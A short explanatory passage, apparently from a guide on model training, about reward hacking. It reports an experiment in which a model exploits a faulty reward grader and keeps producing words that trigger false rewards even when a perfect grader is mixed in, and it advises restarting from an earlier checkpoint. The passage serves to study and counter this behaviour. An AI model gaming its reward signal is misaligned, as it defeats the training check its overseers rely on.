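If the model is exploiting the reward grader, occasionally using a better one may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tried alternating their faulty grader with a perfect one. Using the perfect grader every ten steps turned a plateau into a delay, but they had to use it every two steps to prevent a collapse. Even then, the model kept producing the words that triggered false rewards. It is safer to stop the run, fix the grader and restart from a checkpoint saved before the disagreement began to rise.
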